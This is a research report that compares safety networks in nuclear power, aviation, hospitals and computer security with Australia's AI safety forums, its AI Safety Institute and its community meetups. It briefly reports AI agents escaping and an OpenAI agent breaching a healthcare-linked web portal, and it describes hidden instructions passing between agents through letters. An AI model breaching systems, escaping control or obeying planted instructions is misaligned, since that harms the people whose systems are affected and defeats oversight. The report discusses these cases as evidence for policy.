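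Muehlhauser acknowledges that his impressions come from a few published histories and may be wrong. He also found many of his cases in collections about the achievements of philanthropy, which will contain few failures, so "often work" is weak evidence of a new field's chances. He thinks the funders of bioethics were lucky that their early grants achieved so much.

### Networks that ended with their grants

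Governments have also paid for standing networks. Between 2002 and 2006 the European Union funded 167 Networks of Excellence with €1.2 billion, and the average network had about 30 partners and €7 million. The Commission, the EU's executive, wanted the partners to integrate their research permanently and keep planning and working together after the grant ended.

The European Court of Auditors' *'Networks of Excellence' and 'Integrated Projects' in Community research policy* (2009) examined the results. In a survey, 94% of participants and all coordinators were satisfied with the networking. But none of the networks the auditors examined had become self-sustaining. Most partners had committed only a small part of their research capacity, senior scientists often stayed away, and institutions refused to let a network decide how to use their resources. Five years was also too short to integrate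 institutions that had been competitors.

Members of one information technology network, for example, shared knowledge, built a web portal, started a training school and then won a second grant. The members the auditors visited said they could not continue these activities without EU money.

The Commission disputed the verdict, replying that several networks had reached self-sustained integration and that it might be too soon to judge. It also cited independent experts' reviews of 101 networks, which found that 59 had fully restructured and integrated their activities. The experts and the auditors were probably measuring different things, because a network can work closely together while it has a grant and still collapse afterwards. The auditors visited only eight networks, but a separate study for the Commission also found that only a minority had moved convincingly towards supporting themselves.

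Australia tried a cheaper version, launching 24 research networks with $42 million from the federal government (Williamson, 2004, *ARC research networks up and running*). Each received between $1.5 million and $2.5 million over about five years, or roughly $350,000 a year on average. Applicants could propose any subject, whereas most countries chose the topics in advance (Wixted, 2006, *The Structures, Purpose and Funding of Academic Research Networks*). The winners included networks for nanotechnology, national security and parasitology.

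The Australian Research Council selected applicants on criteria such as track record, breadth of membership and potential for cross-disciplinary work. The scheme seems to have no public evaluation, so although Australia has funded 24 standing networks, it has little evidence from them about how to design one for AI safety.

### What the cases have in common

Sustained funding reliably produced research fields. Genomics and nanotechnology gained scholars, training programmes and a literature of their own, and bioethics did so on perhaps one or two million dollars a year. Steady funding for AI safety research should also produce papers and careers, so these are weak evidence that a programme has achieved its purpose.

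Rules changed when an institution with power needed an answer and had a way to receive it. The NIH had a way to receive advice before the Asilomar conference met, and American courts and hospitals needed someone to consult on medical ethics. The nanotechnology centre had no regulator waiting for its findings. This suggests that organisers should find out who could act on a forum's advice before they choose its guests.

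Funders also influenced which questions the others could pursue. Asilomar's sponsor and guests kept to laboratory safety, genome officials limited their own critics, and synthetic biologists declined to share control of their research. But scientists can more easily ignore an independent group, because it has no control over their work. The genome programme lasted because Congress guaranteed its share of the budget, while the European networks depended on grants that ran out.

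The programmes also had no agreed measure of harm. Nobody could measure how many epidemics the Asilomar guidelines prevented or how much discrimination the genome programme prevented. Networks in industries that record accidents or infections can at least compare the numbers from before and after the network formed.

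## Safety networks in nuclear power, aviation, hospitals and computer security

Nuclear operators count emergency shutdowns, airlines count crashes and intensive care units count infections. Each field has, or had, a network whose members compared their records and pressed the worst performers to improve. All three counts fell, but that doesn't prove the networks caused it, because regulators, manufacturers and professional bodies were working on the same problems at the same time. Computer security has many networks but no comparable measure.

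### Nuclear power

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict regulation, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and within a year every American company that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined.

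The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 oil rig explosion, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods. At that time the United States had 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every 24 months with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team analysed the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and then took a week or two to write and review its report.

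INPO sends the results only to the site's managers and the company's chief executive. It posts useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them the grade of every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. A 5 means the plant shuts down, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. At dinner that evening, INPO congratulates only the companies with a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

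Grades also affect what plants pay for insurance. Their owners insure them through a mutual company that charges well-graded sites less and would quickly discuss dropping a member that left INPO. Other companies also help struggling plants by lending them staff. The companies cooperate because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea and treats the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

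INPO can be slow to act against a bad plant. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job, but the plant closed only when the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered it to in 1987. INPO helped to force out the company's leaders the following year. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO did persuade some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants or delay opening them.

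The best early measurement of the results is in *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996). The paper studies unplanned outages, most of which start with a scram, a rapid automatic shutdown that strains equipment and so raises the risk of a worse failure. A plant that is out of service for months can't have an unplanned outage, so a simple yearly count can make a bad plant look better than it is. The paper instead estimates the risk of an outage while a plant is running, allowing for factors such as the time since its last refuelling. Its data cover 47 plants and 5,349 periods of operation.

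Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. The average run between outages of any kind grew from 26 days to 53. The improvement was concentrated in plants with poor records before the accident, as one would expect if a network focused on its weakest members. However, plants with unusually bad records tend to improve anyway. The NRC also reports that unplanned shutdowns, of which there were about 530 in 1985, had fallen nearly tenfold by 2007.

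It is very hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every company had joined by the end of 1980, so there are no non-members to compare with, and David and colleagues describe the safety efforts as led by the NRC. After the accident the NRC demanded better control rooms and more training, inspected more often, and in the late 1980s kept several plants closed for years. Rust and Rothwell's *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (1995) treats the accident as the start of a sudden, permanent tightening of regulation, and adds that the state bodies that control electricity prices increasingly refused to let companies recover some of their operating costs. Even the sharing of lessons between plants had two sources, since the NRC and the industry each expanded a system for it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*.

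Timing does not settle the matter either, because most of the fall came after 1985, when INPO was well established but the NRC was also at its toughest. Most likely, they strengthened each other. The NRC could close a plant, and INPO paid industry salaries to staff who knew how to run one. The industry also spent a lot on training, and went from 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

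Self-policing in the American oil industry involved a conflict of interest. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards that the government often adopted as regulations, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. An industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon inquiry that its standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. European regulators were also stricter, so the institute's double role can't explain the whole difference.

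### Aviation

In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% in ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Industry and government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) that year. Its members include airline associations, aircraft and engine makers, unions for pilots and air traffic controllers, NASA, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. According to a CAST presentation, members make decisions by consensus and voluntarily commit to carrying them out.

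The team worked on one type of accident at a time, such as runway collisions or crews flying sound aircraft into the ground. According to *Safer Skies*, by the pilots' union ALPA, CAST set up joint analysis teams and then joint implementation teams. Pilots therefore had a say in new procedures before they had to use them.

Much aviation safety information comes from flights that ended safely. Airlines contribute data to a shared system, and crews can confidentially report their own mistakes to a scheme that NASA runs for the FAA. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this scheme as an example of confidentiality encouraging reports. NASA cannot discipline pilots, which surely encourages reporting too.

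CAST cannot punish an airline that ignores its findings. But according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks CAST has identified and those found in the shared data, and they may inspect an airline more closely if it hasn't.

The FAA says the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the whole fall to the safety measures of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). NHTSA (2016), the American road safety agency, more cautiously credits the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

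The earlier trend gives a rough idea of what might have happened without CAST. The Deepwater Horizon inquiry reported that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while flights increased ten- to twentyfold. Accidents per flight therefore fell by 97% or 98% in about 36 years, which is around 10% a year. Ten more years at that pace would have left about a third of the risk. CAST's figure leaves 17%, about half as much. The comparison is crude because the old numbers count major accidents and the new ones measure the risk of death. If progress had already stalled by the 1990s, the team deserves more credit than this comparison suggests.

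CAST then aimed to halve the risk again between 2010 and 2025, but no published result seems to exist yet. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, found that airliners and helicopters had passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in about three years. The records of these encounters existed before the crash, but nobody had changed the helicopter route. The old safety teams have since moved into a new organisation that covers more of aviation.

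### Hospitals in Michigan

Patients in intensive care often receive drugs through a central line, a thin tube whose tip lies in a large vein near the heart. Bacteria that get into the tube go straight into the blood. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the Michigan hospital association recruited units across the state to prevent these infections. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reports results from 103 units.

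Pronovost and colleagues measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one patient with a line for one day counts as one catheter-day. The average fell from 7.7 before the programme to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units were soon reporting no infections. Using a statistical model, they estimated a 66% reduction, less than the 82% fall in the simple average.

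Staff had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, cover the patient with full sterile drapes, insert the central line in the vein under the collarbone where possible, and remove lines that were no longer needed. Doctors already knew most of these steps, but now a nurse watched with a checklist and could stop a doctor who skipped one.

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) argues that the checklist worked only because of the network around it, though many popular accounts credited the checklist itself. Hospital chief executives had to sign a letter of commitment, and each unit appointed a leader who could spend about a tenth of their working time on the project. Teams joined weekly calls at first, then monthly ones, and met every six months at workshops of up to 500 people. There they heard about Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after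 a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. Staff who had thought of infections as a normal part of intensive care came to see them as something they had caused and could prevent.

Every month the units sent their infection counts to the programme team, who showed each hospital how it compared with the others without naming them. If a unit sent no data, the team called the hospital's chief executive, and if that failed it asked the unit to withdraw. No unit withdrew. Nurses could also ring the programme's leaders about a doctor who would not follow the steps. None ever did, but several said that threatening to call was enough.

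This explanation is only an informed interpretation made after the event, since two of its five authors had run the programme and nobody had observed the units while it was under way. The infection counts came from the hospitals themselves, which had reasons to want good figures, but later research makes this less of a concern. Deaths in hospital fell in Michigan relative to 364 hospitals in the surrounding region, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the programme also improved faster than the general trend.

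### The English repetition

England copied the programme from 2009 to 2011 under the name Matching Michigan, and almost every intensive care unit in the country took part. The infection rate in adult units fell 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. The organisers could have reported this as a success if they had compared only the rates before and after, as in Michigan.

The intensive care units joined the programme in four groups at different times, however. Each later group started with about the infection rate that the previous group had reached after its training, so units were improving just as fast while they waited to join. Infections that patients caught before they reached intensive care fell at the same speed, although the programme didn't address them. Some of the waiting units may have started early, since the advice was on a public website, and in that case the comparison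 understates the programme's effect. Even so, the design gives no good evidence that joining made a difference.

*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) is based on about 910 hours of observation in intensive care units, including 17 in the programme. One of the 17 had transformed its practice, and its staff credited the programme. Staff in five others said it had strengthened work already under way, and the remaining 11 units had changed little apart from starting to collect data.

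The infection measures had been government policy in England since 2007. Staff who had already worked hard on them resented a programme that seemed to come too late, and on one unit someone had crossed out "Matching" on the project file and written "Exceeding". Some also suspected that the government agency in charge would use their figures against them.

The English organisers also left out much of the network. Each group of units had two training days but no regular meetings, and the telephone conferences stopped because few people joined. With so little contact, most staff believed that whatever their own unit did was normal. In the one transformed unit, staff learned from the data that infections were far more common than any of them had thought, and a senior doctor insisted that the checklist applied to consultants as well as juniors.

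The programme did lead to better counting of these infections, for which England previously had no national system. Clinicians set up a surveillance scheme afterwards, and *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports its results from 2017 to 2023. A new network in England could now start with a known infection rate.

### Computer security

In November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency then paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up a team to take reports of attacks and coordinate the response. Hundreds of companies, universities and governments now have such incident response teams, and many belong to an international forum founded in 1990.

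The Carnegie Mellon team's one strong way to put pressure on slow software makers is to publish the flaws in their products. When someone reports a flaw, the team tells the maker privately, then normally publishes it after 45 days, whether or not there is a fix. A maker that does nothing will soon have worried customers. The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that public disclosure more than doubled the chance that a maker would release a fix at any given moment. This is one of the few cases in computer security where researchers have measured the effect of a coordinator's rule.

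Information-sharing centres in computer security have less power over their members. The US government called for them in 1998, and banks started the first the following year. A member that spots an attack can report details such as the address it came from or the malicious file it used, and the centre's staff pass them on to other members without naming the victim. Nobody grades the members, and a bank that reads the alerts without contributing any usually faces no penalty.

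That makes sharing a bad deal for whoever does it. Suppose a report costs a bank £10,000 in staff and legal time and saves each of 99 other banks £1,000. The industry gains £89,000 overall, but the bank that reported loses £10,000. It will report only if it expects the others to do the same, and it has little reason to expect that in a centre with hundreds of members who never meet.

In 2015, Congress tried to make sharing less risky with a law that protected companies from being sued for it, and the Department of Homeland Security ran an automatic feed of threat information. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that much of the information lacked the context recipients needed to act on it. A 2024 audit found that use of the feed had dropped to its lowest level since 2017. Legal protection may remove one reason companies don't share information, but it does not ensure that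 their reports are worth the time it takes to write and read them.

Britain also has academic centres of excellence in cyber security research. In 2012, the intelligence agency GCHQ and a public research funder gave this status to the first eight universities. To qualify, a university must show enough research staff, good publications and sustained funding. Similar measures dominated the evidence on genomics and nanotechnology. Nobody seems to have tested whether the centres improved computer security in Britain.

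It would be difficult to test, because computer security has no equivalent of the catheter-day. Companies often don't know that someone has broken into their systems, and those that invest in detection find more intrusions. A rising count can therefore mean more attacks or better detection.

### What AI safety has and lacks

Four conditions recur in the networks with the best records. AI safety has some of each, though in most cases not much.

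| Condition | Nuclear power | US airlines | Michigan hospitals | Security sharing centres | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | Unplanned shutdowns | Risk of death | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | None | None |
| Incident data | Inspections and plant records | Pooled flight data, confidential reports | Monthly counts | Voluntary tips | Press reports, some legal duties |
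| Cost to laggards | Poor grades, higher premiums, shutdown | Closer inspection | Call to the chief executive, removal | Little | Penalties for not reporting |
| Paid coordinator | About 400 staff | Member and government staff | University and hospital association | Centre staff | Government institutes |

The lack of a way to measure AI safety may be the hardest gap to close. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two public databases of AI incidents, which held 905 and 657 entries in May 2024. One includes controversies about AI, while the other includes only harms and near misses. Their data fields differ, and neither offers an incentive to report. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) also reports that standards for definitions, report formats and assessment are missing. Even with a shared format, the number of incidents would be a poor measure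 of safety, because nobody knows how many times AI was used.

A narrower measure is feasible. The department with the faulty welfare agent, and every other agency that uses such a system, could record wrongful denials per 1,000 valid claims. Each would have to check a random sample, since most people who are wrongly denied never appeal. Michigan also started with one type of harm that everyone could count the same way.

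Data on individual incidents are also thin. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that the public databases lack what an investigator would need most, such as logs of what the agent did and details of the system and its tools. Developers and the companies that use their models have this information. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that aviation inspired these databases but that AI has no equivalent of aviation's investigators. METR could examine the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 because OpenAI invited it to, whereas crash investigators don't need an invitation.

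The European Union now requires providers of the most capable general models and of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the reports go to different bodies, none of which has to combine or publish them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The framework paper overlooks California when it claims that no jurisdiction outside the European Union had compulsory AI incident reporting as of May 2026.

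These laws punish companies for failing to report, which is different from pressuring those with bad records. In Michigan, the threat over missing data mattered because people then compared the data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting incident reports does not reduce risk by itself and describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. Forecasting accidents from past reports is established practice in other dangerous industries but has hardly begun in AI.

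AI companies have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Unlike INPO, it doesn't inspect its members or show their chief executives one another's grades, and no insurer charges them more for a bad grade. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, about ten times that of the American government's AI testing centre, and nuclear companies paid it according to how many reactors they owned.

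## National forums on AI safety

Australia held its first national forum on AI safety in November 2024 and its second in July 2026. Between the two, the government founded an AI safety institute, and the department that runs it sponsored the second forum. The first forum may deserve little of the credit for the institute, because the government had promised it six months before the forum met.

### Sydney, November 2024

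The first forum was held at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 November. Its six-member organising committee came from different professions and included Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the university; Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist of the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research body; and Greg Sadler, who ran Good Ancestors, the charity that later polled 139 professionals about the planned safety institute. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* lists eight supporters: five parts of the university, the Gradient Institute, a research organisation called Timaeus, and Open Philanthropy.

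The organisers put attendance at "almost 100" in a press release, *Experts Converge on Sydney to Tackle AI Safety Challenges* (EIN Presswire, 2024). The release went out as the event was starting, so the figure is the size of the guest list, and actual attendance may have differed slightly. The venue could not hold everyone who applied, and Weatherall apologised in the release to those turned away. The committee invited people from mathematics, computing, the natural and social sciences, law, public policy, national security, finance and telecommunications, and gave priority to those with ties to Australia.

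On the first day, everyone heard the same talks. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, opened the event, and speakers introduced the technical problems and the options for governing AI. *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (Nickels, 2024) quotes Weatherall's explanation that the introductory talks "sought to create a common ground among researchers coming from very different disciplines". On the second day, participants split into parallel workshops on Australia's role and other topics. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report gave participants a common text.

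That seems a sensible use of a first day, but people don't get to know each other by sitting in the same audience. At the Scialog meetings, most new teams came out of the smallest groups. The workshops may have included similar groups, but there seems to be no record of who was grouped with whom.

Six participants already belonged to the same national research centre, on automated decision-making and society. Six of the seven speakers Nickels names worked at universities.

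The organisers said in their release that the outcomes would inform policy recommendations, research priorities and "concrete actions", but no list of these seems to have followed. The Digital Sciences Initiative, which helped to fund the forum, wrote in *Australian AI Safety Forum* that the event had created new connections, but did not count them. In *Reflections on the Inaugural Australian AI Safety Forum*, Catherine Meister, who works for another funder, wrote that she had heard much talk of Australia as a middle power that could act as a broker between the United States and China. She thought that a national centre for AI safety might be the next step.

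### From a promise to an institute

Australian experts were campaigning on AI safety well before the forum. In July 2023, Australians for AI Safety published a letter asking Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, to take the subject seriously. Sadler, the group's spokesperson, complained that Husic had dismissed catastrophic risks as "darkly negative", according to the group's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* (2023). Australia signed a declaration on cooperation in the science of AI safety at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and committed to founding an institute.

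Eighteen months passed before it did so. In a second letter, in August 2024, experts wrote that Australia had "yet to position itself to learn from and contribute to growing global efforts" (Australians for AI Safety, 2024). A third letter followed in March 2025, ahead of a federal election. By then Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul declaration that had not delivered an institute (EIN Presswire, *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, 2025). Good Ancestors coordinated this campaign, and *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* describes its scorecard of local candidates' positions and its tools for contacting candidates who had not answered. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* argued on security grounds that Australia should depend less on other countries for technical expertise.

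On 25 November 2025 the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced that the institute would operate inside Ayres's department. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Ayres called the institute a commitment that Australia had made in Seoul, and Charlton said the government was now delivering on it. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they linked the institute to the national AI plan, which came out the following month. They did not mention the forum on either occasion.

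Other organisations had asked for an institute, including the Business Council of Australia and Electronic Frontiers Australia. The engineering academy ATSE pointed out in *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025) that its own report had recommended one. That report had come out only a week earlier, and Ayres said work on the institute had been going on for months, so it can hardly have been the cause.

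### What the first forum may have added

The institute would very probably exist without the forum. The government made the promise before the forum and later gave that promise as its reason for creating the institute. Sadler's group began campaigning 16 months before the forum and continued after it. The forum also closed Husic's own "AI Month", so the minister's department already knew about the subject.

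The forum could still have sped things up, though a delay of another year gives little sign of that. There is a better case that it influenced whom the institute works with. Wilson's department now runs the institute, and one of its first two research projects is with the Gradient Institute, which co-organised the forum. The other is with CSIRO, the national science agency, whose researcher Qinghua Lu spoke there. But CSIRO belongs to the government, and a department looking for AI safety researchers in a country with so few would probably have found the Gradient Institute anyway. The officials who chose these partners could say how they first heard of them, if asked.

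The second forum is the only clear result of the first, since the organisers had said from the start that they wanted the event to be regular.

### The institute's money and work

Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists new government spending on the institute of $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, an average of about $7.5 million a year, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, puts the four-year total at A$29.4 million and asks whether it is enough. She compares this with about A$460 million for the British institute in the 2025 spending review, A$11 million a year for Singapore's and A$50 million over five years for Canada's.

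Australia spends about 27 cents per resident each year and Canada about 24, so Australia's spending per person isn't unusually low. But testing a model costs the same regardless of a country's population, so the total matters more, and Australia's is the smallest of the four.

In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Kate Chaney, an Australian member of parliament, argued for giving the institute up to $100 million a year, about 13 times its present budget. According to her summary of the article (2026), the British institute gets 16 times as much funding as Australia's and has gained early access to major models as a result, including Anthropic's Mythos. Money surely helps, since a company has little reason to show a model to people who lack the staff to test it, but it doesn't guarantee access. The British institute had to wait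 for American reviews in September 2026.

A low budget may also put off recruits. Cyber Daily reported that more than half of respondents to the Good Ancestors poll would not take a job at the institute if its funding were below $10 million a year. The government then provided about three-quarters of that amount. Ninety per cent said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker, and the institute sits inside a government department. The strongest attraction, chosen by 67.9%, was the chance to build international connections.

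On the institute's mission, 58.2% of respondents wanted it to work on both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy, 30.6% on catastrophic risks alone, and 11.2% on the broader harms alone. Good Ancestors had campaigned for the institute, so the survey probably reached people who already cared about extreme risks, and the 30.6% may overstate how common that view is among Australian experts generally. People also don't always turn down a real job over something they called a deal-breaker in a survey. The institute has since hired former staff of its British counterpart and of Google DeepMind.

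When the institute advertised jobs, Good Ancestors urged qualified Australians to apply, and Australians for AI Safety planned two events to explain how public service recruitment works. If some of the staff were hired through these efforts, the country's AI safety community would have changed the institute directly, and those staff would be easy to count.

Charlton gave the fullest account of the work of Australia's AI Safety Institute in a speech at the second forum, published as *AI Safety Forum*. Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, leads the institute, and Paul Salmon, a professor of safety science, was about to join as a research lead. The institute tests new models, informs regulators, and represents Australia in international work on AI safety. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with Britain's and Canada's institutes to share testing methods and expertise. The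 institute says it also has memorandums of understanding with leading AI companies. It takes part in joint international tests, for instance on how models behave in different languages.

The project with the Gradient Institute is about what happens when AI agents from different organisations deal with each other. For example, if the welfare department's agent reads letters written by claimants' agents, a false statement or hidden instruction in a letter could pass from one agent to the next, and no single organisation would see the whole chain. The two institutes are writing a framework to help researchers and officials recognise such risks. CSIRO leads the other project, on how people can check the work of capable AI systems when there is too much of it to read. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

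### Sydney, July 2026

The second forum took place on 7 and 8 July 2026, again at the University of Sydney. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* names the department as the sponsor, while the Australian Government's *AI Safety Forum 2026* listing names the government as the host and lists tickets at $595. A bank or a ministry could easily afford that, but a charity that advises benefit claimants might send nobody.

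Sponsors and hosts limited the discussion in several of the older programmes, as when genome officials overruled their own ethics advisers. The Australian sponsor doesn't seem to have prevented criticism. According to Weatherall, proposals for a much bigger institute budget had strong support at the forum. But the department could easily accept this criticism, because the proposals meant more money for its own institute.

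In his speech, Charlton divided AI safety into two "horizons". The near one covers everyday harms, such as unfair automated decisions about welfare payments. The far one covers new kinds of risk, above all systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. He said good policy must consider both, but spent most of the speech on the far one. Conroy told the forum that the institute would work on both, with particular attention to harms that affect marginalised people.

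The programme also leaned towards advanced systems, because the organisers built it around the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition leaves out bias and privacy. But Monash University's *Our Insights* describes a panel on the social side, which asked who decides what counts as harm and how gender and lived experience influence the answer. Researchers on control of advanced AI and researchers on present harms rarely write papers together, so there is some value in one event including both, though they may not have attended each other's sessions.

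A software engineer who took part wrote a long account of the two days. An academic explained why testing single answers misses failures that occur when an AI agent works for hours. Staff of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, reported that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every six months since 2024. In other sessions, several speakers doubted that Australia could compete in building advanced models and thought it should specialise in testing them or auditing the companies that use them.

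The engineer left having "met many interesting people" and with firmer ideas about checking AI systems after they go into use. Other participants may have benefited in the same way, but this is individual learning. The engineer wrote too soon after the event to report any later work with people from the forum. Charlton, Weatherall and the engineer don't say in their accounts how many people attended.

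### What followed

Charlton told the forum that the time to get ahead of dangerous behaviour by AI systems was while it was "still confined to the testing lab". But Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had already breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system in June, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until September. Many of the country's experts therefore spent two days in July discussing AI agents without knowing about the most relevant Australian case. A better-organised forum wouldn't have helped, because the information was held by a company abroad.

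Parliament had set up a committee on AI in August. On 12 October the committee wrote to the prime minister, citing the breach, and recommended that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting. On 10 November the government proposed compulsory safety standards for the companies that build the most advanced AI, enforced by a new AI safety regulator. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes the committee's final report, which makes 46 recommendations, including more money for the institute. The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it was obliged to report, a protection similar to the one American pilots have when they report their own mistakes.

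In July Charlton was still defending a system in which each existing regulator deals with AI in its own area. The breach probably did more than the forum to change this, but it doesn't explain everything. Weatherall mentioned reports of a change in the government's approach a week after the forum, and parliament created its committee before anyone outside OpenAI is known to have heard of the breach.

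People who organise and attend forums could contribute to the inquiry through submissions. *Sydney Watch Party* advertises a panel by the community group AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, with speakers from Good Ancestors, the Gradient Institute and the Uniting Church, at which people could learn about the committee and start writing a submission. The committee had asked for submissions and would read them, much as the US National Institutes of Health was waiting for advice when the Asilomar conference met. Comparing the submissions with the final report, which shows which proposals the committee adopted, is probably the best way to look for an effect of Australia's AI safety community on policy.

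The Gradient Institute has continued to hold its own events. With the research organisation FAR.AI, it arranged a session on testing advanced models for the week in December 2026 when NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, meets in Sydney. NeurIPS brings thousands of researchers to the city, so a local organiser can reach foreign specialists without paying for their flights. The institute also lists a conversation between Caetano and Yoshua Bengio on what it would take to trust a claim of safety when AI systems build other AI systems.

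### Meetups at six dollars a connection

Between forums, Australians who care about AI safety can meet through AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, the group behind the panel. It runs meetups and training and publishes a newsletter. In a 2025 funding appeal, its co-founder Yanni Kyriacos wrote that monthly meetups in six cities over nine months had drawn more than 350 different people and created over 700 "AI safety connections" for $3,600 in marketing, food and drink. That is about $5 per connection, which the appeal gives as "≤ $6".

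Kyriacos estimated these connections rather than counting them. The appeal explains that the estimate for a careers conference assumes each person met at least three new people. The other totals also imply assumptions about how many new people each participant met. Because a connection joins two people, that number is twice the number of connections divided by the number of participants.

| Event | Participants | Connections claimed | New people each must have met |
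|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly meetups | 350+ | 700+ | 4 |
| Careers conference | 55+ | 100+ | 3.6 |
| Online networking, four sessions | 43 | 110–215 | 5–10 |

Four new people is believable for a meetup, since about ten people usually came. The careers figure is a little high for the stated method, because 55 people who each met three others would make only about 83 connections. The upper end of the online range is the least plausible. Four sessions with 43 participants had about 11 people each, so 215 connections would require everyone to have met everyone else in their session.

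The larger weakness is that a connection here means only that two people met, and the appeal does not report whether any of them spoke again. The experiment at Harvard produced one additional joint grant application for about every 840 pairs who shared a room. At that rate, 700 connections would lead to about one additional application. The true number could be higher, because people at a meetup of ten presumably talk to each other more than people in a room of 35 do. It could also be lower, because many people go to meetups to learn or to find a job rather than a research partner.

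The $6 figure also excludes the organiser's time. Kyriacos ran the group full-time and asked for a salary of US$96,000. If the meetups took a fifth of that time over nine months, they cost another $14,400, bringing the total to about $26 per connection. This is still cheap, and the volunteers who hosted the meetups were unpaid.

Some of the group's other results are closer to outcomes. It ran question-and-answer sessions with employers, and Kyriacos credits one of these with contributing to more than 65 applications from the region. One candidate reached a trial period at a research organisation. The group also started a technical training course and recruited 21 people for the first round. One of its stated goals is to create jobs, collaborations and organisations "that otherwise wouldn't have existed". That is the right test, but the appeal gives no evidence of what applicants would have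 done without the group. Kyriacos was the only staff member and admitted having to choose between measuring the programmes and running them.

Before May 2024, two founders ran the group in their spare time, for a combined total of less than ten hours a week. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on extreme risks, then covered a full-time director for a year. In the appeal, Kyriacos warned that the group would go back to relying on volunteers unless it received money within two months, and asked for US$121,070 to keep it going for another year. In *Bridge Funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)*, Kyriacos also sought money to open a shared office with eight desks while the Long-Term Future Fund and another foundation decided whether to fund it.

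The group was still holding events in 2026, so it survived in some form. But one fund's decision could have ended the only paid job connecting AI safety people across the two countries, around the time the government was designing its institute. Running the group for a year would have cost US$121,070 (roughly A$190,000), about 2.5% of the institute's annual funding.

### New Zealand

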